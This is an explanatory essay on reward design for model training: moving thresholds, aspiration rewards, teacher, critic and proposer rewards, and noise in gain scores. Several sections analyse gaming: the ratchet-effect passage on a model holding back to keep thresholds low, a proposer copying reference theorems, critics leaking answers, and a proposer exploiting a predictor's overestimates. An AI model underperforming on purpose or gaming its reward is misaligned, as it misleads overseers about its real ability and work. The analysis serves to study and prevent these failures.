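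Part of the benefit may not come from the moving threshold. On the two-dimensional problems, a perfect packing scored 1 and the next best 0.96, and the network trained on unranked scores had difficulty learning from such a small difference. Ranking increases the difference from 0.04 to 2 whenever the threshold falls between the two scores. A fixed threshold between them would do the same, as would multiplying the unranked score by 50, but the experiment tested neither.

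### A steady pass rate

With a fixed threshold, a model might pass 1% of its tasks at the start of training and 99% at the end, and it learns slowly at both stages. Setting the threshold at the 75th percentile of the model's own scores keeps the pass rate near 25%. If the model passes each task with that probability, about 10% of groups of eight attempts provide no signal, because all eight pass or all eight fail. That share is 0.8% with a threshold at the 50th percentile and 43% at the 90th.

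The pass rate varies somewhat because the buffer includes scores from earlier rounds. Laterre and colleagues had the model play 50 games per round, so the 250 scores covered five rounds. While the model is improving quickly, most of those scores come from weaker versions of it, and more than a quarter of its new games pass. If it suddenly gets worse, fewer pass until the old scores leave the buffer.

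Tasks of unequal difficulty cause more trouble. Suppose the model scores between 0.92 and 0.98 on easy problems and between 0.70 and 0.80 on hard ones, and the threshold is 0.85. Every attempt at an easy problem then earns 1 and every attempt at a hard one earns −1, however good the attempt is for that problem. The overall pass rate looks reasonable, but no problem has both passes and failures, so the reward mostly reflects which problems are easy.

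Laterre and colleagues considered two remedies. The first is to adjust the ranking for how hard each problem is, but that information is rarely available. The second is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and rank those attempts against each other. They tried the second and saw no improvement, probably because their problems were all about equally hard. Group-relative training also compares attempts at the same problem, but it has no threshold that carries over from one round to the next.

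### When the same position changes value

Ranked Reward also makes it harder to estimate how well a game is going. The network predicts the final reward from a partly filled bin, and the tree search uses this prediction to choose placements. A position that leads to a score of 0.85 is worth 1 early in training but −1 once the threshold has risen above 0.85, so the network must keep correcting estimates that were right when it learned them. It also trained on the last 500 games with the rewards they originally earned, so two games with the same score could have opposite rewards.

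In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) trained a program on a simple chess-like game in which two kings try to get past each other. They wanted it to win quickly as well as often, without having to decide how many points a fast win should be worth. They set the reward for each game to the share of recent games with a worse outcome, so a win that was better than 80% of recent results would earn 0.8. The reward for the same result can therefore change as the program improves.

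Their network predicts the outcome of the game instead of the reward. It estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remain before a win or a loss. A separate calculation uses the latest games to turn this prediction into a reward. For example, the network might predict a 60% chance of winning in 11 moves, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of games beaten, early | Share of games beaten, later |
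|---|---|---|---|
| Win in 11 moves | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Draw | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Loss in 14 moves | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward | | 0.635 | 0.415 |

The position loses a third of its value as faster wins become common, but the network's prediction stays correct and needs no retraining.

The program learned slowly at first because it played at random and had no earlier games to compare with, but it then learned to play perfectly. A program rewarded only for winning kept making moves that delayed its wins, and it put up weaker resistance when it was losing. Schmidt and colleagues used one ranking for all starting positions, even though some were much better for one side, and the program still learned. Unequal difficulty may therefore do little harm when the differences are modest. Group-relative training has no network that predicts rewards, so a moving threshold would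 not cause this problem there.

### Expectation and aspiration

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. They simulated simple agents whose reward combined three terms:

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,[r - Q(s,a)] + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, which acts as its expectation. This expectation changes with the agent's experience, like the threshold in Ranked Reward. The designer sets the aspiration level $\rho$, which stays fixed unless they change it.

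The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares looking for food worth a reward of 1. For each kind of reward, the researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level. The table gives the average lifetime total of food rewards, minus any penalties from poisoned squares. The last column combines the expectation and aspiration terms.

| Environment | Task reward only | Relative to expectation | Relative to aspiration | Both |
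|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Rewarding the agent relative to its aspiration level worked well because it encouraged exploration. An empty square earns 0, which is below the aspiration level, so the agent lowers its estimate for every empty square it visits. Squares it hasn't tried still have an estimate of zero, so they look better than the empty ones it has visited.

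Rearranging the learning rule shows that a fixed aspiration level is another way of setting the agent's initial estimates. In a task that never ends, subtracting $\rho$ from every reward lowers the value of every action by $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore behaves like an ordinary one whose estimates all start at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which is 90 for an aspiration level of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99. Dubey and colleagues report that high initial estimates could not reproduce the benefit of comparison, but this algebra implies that they should if they start at exactly $\rho/(1-\gamma)$.

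Comparing rewards with expectation changes more. If this is the agent's only reward, with weight $w$, its estimates settle where

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{w\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}{1 + w}$$

This is the equation for an ordinary agent with a discount factor of $\gamma/(1+w)$. With $w = 0.9$, the best weight when the food moved, the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.52. Distant rewards then count for much less, which can change the optimal behaviour. The agent also never forms a very high estimate for the old food location, so it stops going there sooner once the food has gone.

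These rewards had drawbacks, and the right aspiration level depended on the task. It was 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food and 0.05 when it had to find its way back each time. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, even a level of 0.001 led some agents to avoid the food, because eating sent them back to the start, where repeated visits had made their estimates very low. One agent took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life fixed this, so in this case the standard had to fall as the agent improved.

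In other tests, the agents repeatedly chose among ten options with random payoffs. When the payoffs drifted continually, agents with a steadily rising aspiration level earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for agents given only the task reward and 30,880 for agents with a fixed level. When all the options were about equally good, comparing payoffs with an aspiration level didn't change the agents' choices, but it made their own rewards much lower. If reward stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues tentatively suggest, those agents were dissatisfied without choosing any better.

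### Systems that try to set records

Some recent systems aim to beat the best known solution to a problem, such as the fastest program for a calculation. Most are rewarded for the level of performance they reach, rather than for improvement.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one problem at a time. Their system, TTT-Discover, needs only one excellent solution, so the average quality of the others doesn't matter. They define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best known one, but the reward doesn't depend on that best known score. The reward for a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, is inversely proportional to its running time. For mathematical bounds, the reward is proportional to the bound when higher is better and to its inverse when lower is better.

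Paying only for the amount by which a solution beats the record would give the model no signal until it had already set a new one. Subtracting the record from every score would avoid this but change nothing. TTT-Discover weights each solution by

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\,[e^{\beta R}]}$$

where $R(a)$ is its score and the average covers solutions written from the same starting point. Subtracting the record from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which cancels.

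The formula concentrates training on the best solutions, and the system adjusts $\beta$ to control how strongly. Suppose three solutions score 1.0 and a fourth scores 1.1. When $\beta$ is 2, the best solution has a weight of 0.16 and the others −0.05, after subtracting a baseline of 1. When $\beta$ is 20, these weights become 1.84 and −0.61. A larger $\beta$ can thus keep the training signal from small improvements strong late in training, as a rising threshold does.

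The system also starts many attempts from good earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both parts on a kernel competition. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best kernel from each run. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Starts from earlier solutions | Starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
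| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made by far the largest difference. Training on the average reward added little, but training that favoured the best solutions brought the time below the human record. The system also improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It did not beat the record on a related inequality or in a second kernel competition.

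Later research on similar problems has kept the absolute reward. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) leaves TTT-Discover's verifiers unchanged and tries to make the solutions more varied. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that generates ideas for a larger one, and uses the verifier's score as the reward.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write and revise kernels over several turns. A correct kernel scores

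$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

and an incorrect one scores zero. $T_{\text{reference}}$ is the running time of a standard version in PyTorch, a common programming library, so a kernel twice as fast scores 2.3. The reference never changes as the model improves. Each turn earns its own score plus 0.4 times the next one, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on.

Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half the reference speed, and the third is correct and runs at 1.5 times the reference speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, and the rewards for the three turns are 0.61, 1.52 and 1.8. The failed first kernel receives credit because it led to better ones, but a good first kernel would also have received credit for its own score. After this training, the model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the reference speed, compared with 0.85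 for a model trained on single attempts and 0.53 before training.

Some systems do reward a new best result, but only within one attempt or search. *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly removes part of a solution and rebuilds it. The rebuilding step gets the largest reward for beating the best solution so far, less for beating only the previous one, and a penalty or small reward otherwise. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a failed attempt partial credit for following the path of a successful one, but only when it gets further along that path than before. Otherwise, an agent could get the same credit repeatedly by returning to places it had already visited.

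*APEX* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to climb onto high platforms and penalises it at every time step in which it fails to get further than its previous best. The size of the advance doesn't matter, which the paper says avoids encouraging the robot to rush. Because each advance raises the threshold for the next, this reward favours slow progress unless reaching the goal ends the attempt or other rewards favour speed. For example, a robot that covers a metre in two time steps and then stands still for eight incurs eight penalties, while one that covers a tenth of a metre in each of the ten steps incurs none.

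### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory gets a bonus every year it produces more than the year before. Last year it made 100 machines, and it can now make at most 110. If it makes 110 straight away, it earns one bonus and then cannot improve further, but if it adds one machine a year, it earns ten bonuses. Good work this year raises next year's standard, so the managers do better by hiding what the factory can do.

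A moving threshold can create the same incentive. Suppose a model could score 0.95 on every problem and, for simplicity, that its threshold starts at 0.78 and is then always its score from the previous round. Under Ranked Reward's rules, if the model scores 0.95 immediately, it wins once and then ties in every later round, where its reward averages zero. If it raises its score by 0.01 per round, it wins 17 rounds in a row.

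With the full buffer and a threshold at the 75th percentile, the model could keep earning reward indefinitely by solving only some problems well. If it scores 0.95 on a fifth of the problems and 0.60 on the rest, the threshold is 0.60. The good solutions earn 1 and the poor ones tie, earning zero on average, so the average reward is 0.2. If it scored 0.95 every time, every solution would tie and the average reward would be zero. The exception for perfect scores removes this incentive if the model can reach 1, because a perfect solution always earns 1. Laterre and colleagues cut their items from a single square or cube, so every problem had a perfect solution, but most practical problems have no known maximum.

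Rewarding the size of the improvement creates a weaker incentive to hold back. If each round's reward is the current score minus the previous one, raising the score by 1 adds 1 to this round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ between rounds, the net gain is $1 - \gamma$. This is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1 but never negative, so holding back helps only if a high score has a downside, such as effort or a penalty for length.

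A trained model has an incentive to hold back in this way only if its results influence later thresholds and its training objective counts the rewards from later rounds. In *Kevin*, the objective counts later turns, but the model can't change the reference speed. In Ranked Reward, the model's scores determine later thresholds, but the algorithm scores each game separately. If a model facing a threshold of 0.78 produces solutions that score 0.60 and 0.95, the first earns −1 and the second earns 1, so training makes the better one more likely. The worse solution helps lower the next threshold, but its reward doesn't count that effect. Laterre and colleagues report no sign of deliberate underperformance.

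This differs from a model that writes a poor first answer to earn a bonus for correcting it. In that case, a single reward covers both answers, so the objective includes the later one by design.

### Can training count later rounds by accident?

Scoring each round separately may not rule out the ratchet effect, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their very small test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, so its reward in each round depends on both its current and previous actions.

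| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A model makes a similar trade when it scores low to get an easier threshold. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next round and defect.

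Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. Each agent's own training still didn't account for the future, but agents that had been cooperating scored higher than those that had been defecting, so population-based training copied them.

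Krueger and colleagues tested two explanations separately. In one experiment, an outer policy-gradient algorithm adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over one or more rounds. The agents learned to cooperate when the total covered more than one round, but not when it covered only one. A longer time horizon in the outer process is therefore enough for them to learn to cooperate.

The other experiment had no outer process. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of zero. In three runs out of five, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives the rewards for defecting twice in a row (−0.5) and cooperating twice in a row (0). It then overestimates the value of cooperating, because its estimates mix the effect of its current action with the effect of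 its previous one.

Both routes could matter for a moving threshold. Developers often run training several times with different settings and keep the best run. If each run has its own threshold and the developers compare average rewards, they may choose a run that earned more because its threshold stayed low. They can avoid this by comparing scores instead of rewards.

The learner could confuse current actions with earlier ones if it pools experience from many rounds without recording the threshold. A score of 0.80 may earn the reward a quarter of the time during a weak period, and a score of 0.90 may earn it equally often during a strong one. When the two periods are averaged together, weak play can look as good as strong play. Comparing solutions only under the same threshold prevents this.

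As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the agents between copies of the environment so that each one inherits the consequences of another's actions. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendations, where population-based training made the system more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster. For a moving threshold, the equivalent remedy would be to judge each model against the recent scores of other models in training.

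These experiments are old, and the policy-gradient agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. The experiments show that an outer process can reward an agent for preparing easier rounds, but they don't measure how often this happens when developers train language models. They also don't test a model that understands how its threshold works and plans across rounds. Such a model might hold back even if the algorithm scored every round separately, provided it had somehow acquired the goal of earning reward in later rounds.

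A designer can also prevent the threshold from falling, so that poor results never make later rounds easier. The model could still get more reward overall by improving slowly, and one lucky score could leave the threshold too high for it to reach.

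## Paying one model for another model's improvement

A moving threshold is based on a model's own recent results. Developers can also reward one model for how much another improves. A teacher might write practice problems for a student model, a critic might comment on another model's answer, or a proposer might suggest changes to a training recipe. The rewarded model usually can't control the other model's starting level, so it can't increase its reward by lowering that level.

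| Rewarded model | Level before | Level after | What sets the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Student's accuracy on hard problems | Its accuracy after training on the teacher's problems | The student's earlier training |
| Critic | Quality of the first answer | Quality of the revision | The model that answers |
| Proposer | Error of a model trained with a reference recipe | Error with the proposed change | The researchers |

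### Learning progress and half-solved tasks

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines learning progress as the change in a student's performance:

$$LP = m(\theta') - m(\theta)$$

Here $m$ is the student's score, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the student's parameters before and after one teaching step. The paper compares this reward with a reward for bringing the student to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Rewarding learning progress gives the teacher feedback after every step on whether it helped or hurt, and this produced better teachers in the paper's experiments.

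A teacher that chooses tasks by the student's learning progress avoids both mastered and impossible tasks, because the student's score doesn't change on either. A teacher rewarded for the student's errors would avoid only the mastered tasks.

| Sequence | Error before practice | Error after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same symbol every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A long repeating pattern | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
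| Coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A teacher rewarded for its student's errors would keep choosing tasks like predicting coin tosses, which nobody can learn to do. *CompassPlay* (2026) cites a 2017 method by Matiisen and colleagues as an example of using learning progress to choose tasks.

Measuring progress requires training the student and testing it before and after. A rule that needs less compute rewards the teacher for tasks that the student solves about half the time, which takes only a few attempts to check. This rule relies on the earlier $p(1-p)$ argument that training raises a task's pass rate fastest when the rate is 50%. At 0% or 100%, training usually doesn't raise it at all, as Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO*.

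That argument is about progress on the practice task itself, but a teacher is usually meant to improve the student on other tasks. In the made-up example below, the goal is to solve hard calculus problems, and the half-solved reward is $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the pass rate.

| Practice task | Pass rate | Half-solved reward | Gain on the hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 1 | 0 |
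| Chain-rule exercise | 80% | 0.4 | 3 points |
| One of the hard problems | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The half-solved rule ranks the coin toss first, while a reward for the gain on the hard problems ranks the exercise first.

### A teacher rewarded for its student's gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of reward in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one as teacher and one as student. The hard problems were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts.

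The teacher writes sets of questions with answers, without ever seeing the hard problems. The student trains on each set for a few steps and is then tested on a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy. Every set starts from the same student, so the student's earlier accuracy serves as a shared baseline, and the teacher can't damage the student with one set and earn a reward for repairing it with the next.

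When the teacher's average reward stays above a fixed threshold for several steps, a student trained on the best set replaces the starting student. The teacher's success therefore makes later gains harder, as with other moving thresholds, but the reward for each set doesn't include this effect.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to these promotions. They measured the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would be right. Adding the questions raised this chance by 9.3 percentage points on problems from MATH, roughly doubling it, and by 4.2 points on HARP, another mathematics dataset. Using more compute to train on the hard problems alone didn't close the gap.

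Teachers trained with the half-solved reward did worse. They lost about 70% of the variety in the original model's questions, and their students' results differed widely from run to run, with some students' performance collapsing. Yet 55% of these teachers' questions came with correct answers, compared with 33% of the promotion questions. Sundaram and colleagues think the lack of variety probably explains the worse results. The half-solved rule scores each question separately, so ten versions of the same good question can all earn the full reward. Testing the student after it trains on the whole set gives the teacher an incentive to vary its questions.

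The drawback is the amount of computation required. *CompassPlay* describes a reimplementation of SOAR in which each update of the teacher required 16 student training runs and 17 evaluations. The teacher wrote 256 problems per update in four groups of 64, and every problem in a group received the same reward, whether or not it was useful. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). Average accuracy on programming tests fell from 46.6% before training to 42.2% at the end. This was a single run with a different model and five departures from the original method, so it is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of how well it works.

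### Predicting a task's value from gradients

*CompassPlay* proposes a cheaper estimate of how much a task would help. The method takes the gradient $g$ of the student's error on a verified solution to the new task and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of its error on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new task lowers the reference error by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

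The inner product $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so practice on the new task should also help with the reference problems. A task can raise this number just by having a large gradient, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients instead. This gives each task its own reward without training a copy of the student. Only tasks that the student solves in some attempts but not all can receive a reward.

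In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model both wrote and solved programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The comparison method rewarded the model for writing tasks with a low pass rate, as long as it solved them at least once. Over three runs of each method, the gradient reward scored 58.4% on programming tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the comparison method. But computing gradients takes extra time. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by only 1.0 and 0.7 points, and at 40 GPU-hours the comparison method was ahead.

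In a second experiment, the proposer could see the reference problem and learned to copy it. The proposer read a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one. The reference gradient came from the proof of the original theorem, so copying the theorem gave an almost perfect match. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by the share of words that differed from the original kept copying below 0.5% later in training.

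With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems after 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 theorems with 40% less compute. That saving looks large partly because progress had nearly stopped, with at most 21 more theorems proved in the last 57 iterations. Each method had only one run.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

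A critic can be rewarded sooner than a teacher, because the other model only has to revise its answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic to comment on answers to GSM8K problems. A separate model, kept fixed while the critic trained, wrote and revised the answers. The researchers tried three rewards for the critic.

| First answer, revision | Final answer | Change | Correction |
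|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards differ only by the score of the first answer, which the critic can't affect, so they have the same gradient on average. Both made the critic too cautious. The other model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't become much better at fixing wrong answers. With the correction reward, it fixed more mistakes but was more likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

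For example, suppose 60% of first answers are right and the critic can't tell which ones. If the critic always recommends a change, the other model fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones.

| Critic's behaviour | Average reward, final answer | Average reward, correction |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends keeping the answer | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Always recommends a change | 0.50 | 0.164 |
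| Recommends a change only for wrong answers | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The critic would earn the most under either reward by judging answers correctly. Until it can, it earns more under one reward by leaving every answer alone and under the other by changing every answer. Xi and colleagues found that training with any of their three rewards did not produce a critic that judged both right and wrong answers well.

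They therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the initial answer was right. The second rewarded it for a correct final answer, while still giving some reward for correct judgments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report improvements of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for accurate judgments with one for better revisions.

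*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used another model as a judge for tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, where answers are not simply right or wrong. The model that wrote the first answer made five revisions based on each critique. The judge compared each revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order to avoid bias. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won, with a tie counting as half.

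Before training, revisions guided by a 7-billion-parameter critic beat the first answers in 70.8% of comparisons. Training the critic with this reward raised the figure to 81.1%, while training it on a judge's preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3%. The critiques a judge preferred were evidently not always the most useful. GPT-4 decided the test comparisons, and a different model supplied the training rewards.

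This reward uses the first answer as a threshold. If that answer is so poor that every revision beats it, every critique gets a reward of 1 and the critic learns nothing about which was most helpful. Unlike a model in two-attempt training, the critic can't create these easy cases itself, because it doesn't write the first answers.

### Giving away the answer

A critic or tutor can also raise the other model's score by telling it the answer. A prompt in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tells the critic to give feedback without direct solutions. But if a critic gets more reward for giving solutions, training may teach it to ignore that instruction.

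Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the developer wants. A developer who only wants a correct program may not mind if the critic writes the repair, but giving away the answer defeats the purpose of tutoring. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) found that two large general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek V3, produced the largest gains in students' solve rates but leaked many solutions. LearnLM 2.0, a model built for tutoring, leaked very few and produced only a small gain.

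The choice of test can change which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose a tutor tells a student that the answer to a question is 42. The student goes from 0% to 100% on that question but stays at 0% on a similar question with different numbers. An explanation might take the student to 70% on the first question and 60% on the second. The tutor then earns more by giving the answer if the student is tested on the first question, but more by explaining if the student is tested on the second.

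*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) likewise concludes that how a designer measures learning determines whether the reward favours teaching the student or telling it the answer. It reports that a 27-billion-parameter tutor trained under suitable conditions was rated highest for teaching quality among the tutors tested on MathDial, a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues. The student was a language model whose parameters never changed, so the tutor may have learned to handle that model's particular mistakes. The tests also covered only similar mathematics problems.

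When the student model is fixed, all its learning takes place in the conversation. *Sherpa* (2026) measures the student's unaided performance by testing the same model without the conversation. That score is presumably the baseline, since a fixed model keeps nothing once the conversation is removed. A reward for improvement over that baseline measures how well the student uses what it has just read, not lasting knowledge.

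### Proposing changes to a training run

Rewards for changes to how a model is trained are the slowest to obtain, because testing a single idea can take a full training run. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose such changes, for example to the learning rate or the layout of the network. Another model turns each proposal into a working recipe, which is then used to train a small language model from scratch.

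Let $b_e$ be the average error of models trained with the unchanged reference recipe for task $e$, and $\ell$ the error with the proposed change. The gain is

$$g = b_e - \ell$$

The researchers estimate $b_e$ from three training runs and keep it fixed as the proposer improves. Success therefore doesn't raise the standard, and the proposer can't choose an easy starting point.

Measuring every gain would have been far too expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that a typical training schedule needs 25,600 proposals. At 45 GPU-hours each, that comes to 1,152,000 GPU-hours and costs over $16 million. They instead asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to predict each gain from records of real experiments. The predicted gain $\hat g$ becomes the reward

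$$r = \text{clip}(\hat g / \tau_e,\ -6,\ 6)$$

where clipping limits the result to between −6 and 6. The scale $\tau_e$ is either the standard deviation of the three reference runs or a measure of how widely the predicted gains for that task vary, whichever is larger. On two of the test tasks, the standard deviations were 0.0007 and 0.0056. If these set the scale, a gain of 0.0056 would be worth 8 on the first task, cut to 6, but only 1 on the second.

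The algorithm samples eight proposals for the same task and subtracts their average reward, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so without the scale $\tau_e$, tasks with large gains would dominate training. All eight proposals share the reference error, so it mostly cancels and mainly affects where clipping begins.

The weakness of a fixed reference is that a good change earns the same gain every time the model proposes it. Lin and colleagues therefore rank a repeat of an earlier proposal, or of the reference recipe, below every valid new idea in its group. If the valid new ideas earn 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, a repeat earns −1.5, one less than the worst, however large its predicted gain. Proposals also earn a small bonus for taking a less common approach, and any that the builder can't implement earn −6.

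### When predicted gains stop being real

The remaining weakness is the predictor, because training favours any proposal whose gain the predictor overestimates. For NanoChat, a family of models, one change to how often parameters are updated had a predicted reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real value was about −1.46. When the experimental records stayed fixed, the proposer used this change in 30% of its NanoChat proposals at first and 79% by step 64.

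To fix this, Lin and colleagues paused training three times, ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the real results to the records. In the first round, five of the seven proposals using the NanoChat change did worse than the reference, and the share of proposals using it then fell to 8% by step 64. Over a longer run with fixed records, the rate at which the predictor picked the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than chance. With updated records, it was still 61%.

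They then trained models to test four proposals in each of 60 research situations. The table gives the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| The 27-billion-parameter model before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experimental records | 6.2 | 29.6% |
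| The trained model | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained model used 200 real runs and cost $56,100 in total, including its own training, compared with $60,000 for collecting the 300 records. Choosing which proposals to run also mattered. With the same number of runs, the average gain was 14.8 if all the records came from before training and 10.8 if the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals during training.

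The gains differed widely between model families. The trained proposer gained 67.6 on Qwen3 models and 7.4 on OLMo-3 models, but lost 1.9 on NanoChat, where no method produced much improvement. Without Qwen3, its average gain was 4.4, compared with at most 3.1 for the other methods. A large gain may therefore reflect a weak reference recipe as well as a good proposal, and a proposer free to choose its own tasks could earn more reward by choosing ones with weak reference recipes.

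## Measurement error in levels, gains and records

A change to a training recipe can look like an improvement by chance, because the same recipe gives slightly different results with different random seeds. Lin and colleagues allow for this by scaling each predicted gain partly by the spread of the reference runs. Other rewards have the same problem whenever the score depends on a small set of tests, a few sampled answers or an inconsistent judge.

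Suppose a program's true level is 70 out of 100, and each measurement adds a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent makes nine edits that don't affect the true level, and the designer scores the program once at the start and once after each edit. The table gives the average total reward under each rule.

| Reward | Without error | With error |
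|---|---|---|
| Final level | 70 | 70 |
| Signed changes | 0 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | 25.4 |
| New records only | 0 | 7.7 |
| 1 for reaching 75 at the end | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 for reaching 75 at any time | 0 | 0.82 |

The gains-only rule counts every upward error and ignores the downward ones, so a useless agent collects 25 points. Signed changes are right on average, but their total is less precise than the final score. It equals the last score minus the first, and the variances of independent errors add:

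$$\text{Var}(e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

The standard deviation therefore rises from 5 points to 7.1. Errors in the eight scores in between cancel if each score is both the new level for one edit and the reference level for the next. If the designer instead scored the program afresh before and after every edit, the errors would accumulate, and the total would have a standard deviation of 21 points.

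Group-relative training avoids the extra error if all the answers in a group share one measured reference level, since that level cancels.

### How reliable a gain is

Psychologists define the reliability of a score as the share of its variance that comes from true differences between the people tested. Suppose the scores before and after a course have the same variance and the same reliability $\rho$, their errors are independent, and the correlation between them is $r$. The reliability of the gain is then

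$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If the scores before and after the course each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the gain has a reliability of only 0.5. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is true variance and 0.1 is error. The true variance of the gain is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, and its error variance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Subtraction removes most of the true differences between people, because those who score well before the course also tend to score well after it, but the error variances add.

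Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, however researchers adjust them. To compare two teaching methods, for example, they recommended comparing the final scores and using the first scores only for statistical adjustment. They objected mainly to calculating gains for individuals. For a group, they considered the difference between the average scores before and after the best estimate of the average gain.

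Later researchers defended gain scores. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that the formula assumes equal variances, which is the least favourable case when the two reliabilities are equal. Teaching often changes how widely scores vary, since most pupils know little about a new subject at first. If the later scores in the example had twice the standard deviation of the earlier ones, the reliability of the gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.72. Subtraction also removes errors that affect both tests alike, which makes the gain more reliable. With the original true scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the reliability would be 0.67. Williams and Zimmerman claim only that gain scores can be reliable in principle, not that they usually are.

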